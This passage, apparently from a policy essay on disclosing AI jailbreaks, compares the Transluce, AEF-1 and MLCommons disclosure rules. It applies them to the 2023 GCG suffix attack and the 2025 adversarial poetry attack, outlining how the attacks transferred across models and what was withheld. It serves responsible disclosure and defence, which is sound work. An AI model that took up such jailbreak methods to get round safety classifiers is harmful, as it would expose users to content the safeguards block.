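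Their method is more cautious than the calculation above. They treat every publication as irreversible and judge it by its worst realistic harm instead of the harm they typically expect. They also consider whether attackers lack information or materials, since a detailed answer matters less to someone who can't obtain the ingredients. For mass-casualty weapons, they expect to publish, at most, results pooled across all the models in a benchmark.

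MLCommons expects to publish individual models' results on child sexual exploitation once it can give margins of error. Child-safety experts told it that these results would help organisations that respond to such abuse. So a very harmful subject, even one where nobody has a lawful use for the content, doesn't automatically call for more secrecy about which products fail.

MLCommons has no equivalent of the 60-day limit for the attack prompts and code it withholds. In Maple and colleagues' approach, even developers learn only in general terms how their model failed and don't see the test prompts, because they could otherwise train on them. This is reasonable for a benchmark but would work badly for a single newly found jailbreak. Anthropic's fast classifier updates depend on real examples, and a company with only a general description would need longer to produce a fix.

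### Two earlier cases under these rules

The 2023 suffix attack and the 2025 poetry attack show where the rules differ. The table gives one interpretation of what to do under each rule in both cases.

| | GCG, 2023 | Adversarial poetry, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the finders did | Gave companies a few days' notice, then published the method and code | Told the companies, then published the idea and withheld the poems |
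| Transluce | Up to 60 days' notice, some suffixes held back, code left to judgement | Up to 60 days' notice, then publication much as it happened |
| AEF-1 | A published policy to follow, if the work counted as an evaluation | The same |
| MLCommons | Publish success rates and the general type of attack, restrict the code | Publish overall rates for each model, perhaps without mentioning poetry |

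Transluce's policy would mainly have changed when GCG was published. Zou and colleagues' attack worked on many requests and several companies' models, and the companies could at least block known attack strings. That probably makes it a security vulnerability, although the answers it produced in 2023 gave criminals little help. The policy is less clear about whether to release the code. Transluce may withhold material that would primarily benefit attackers, especially when nobody can patch the affected models. The code let people attack downloaded models indefinitely, but defenders' recorded use of it is at least as great as attackers'.

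MLCommons' criteria give stronger grounds for restricting the code. GCG transferred between models, ran automatically and worked on open-weight models that nobody could recall. Only its low severity counted in favour of release. Applying those criteria would have kept the code from some people who wanted to misuse it, but only for a few months, until PAIR, an easier method, was published. University researchers would also have had to apply for access to what became a standard test. An embargo of up to 60 days, followed by release of the code, would probably have been better, since it would have given companies time to try a filter and burdened researchers very little.

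The poetry attack is a harder case for both Transluce's policy and the calculation. Bisconti and colleagues had already taken most of the steps in the policy. Its 60-day limit would have mattered here, because most of the companies didn't respond and their silence couldn't have extended the wait. But withholding the poems prevented little harm, since the published idea was like the description that causes 90% of the harm in the calculation.

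MLCommons reports broad categories of attack without identifying the attacks it used. The same approach to the poetry attack could have meant reporting that models fail when a request changes style, and telling only the nine companies tested which style. This would have protected users better for a while, at least at companies that acted on the warning. It would also have kept the idea from all the small vendors outside those nine, and most of them would have had no way of knowing what to ask for.
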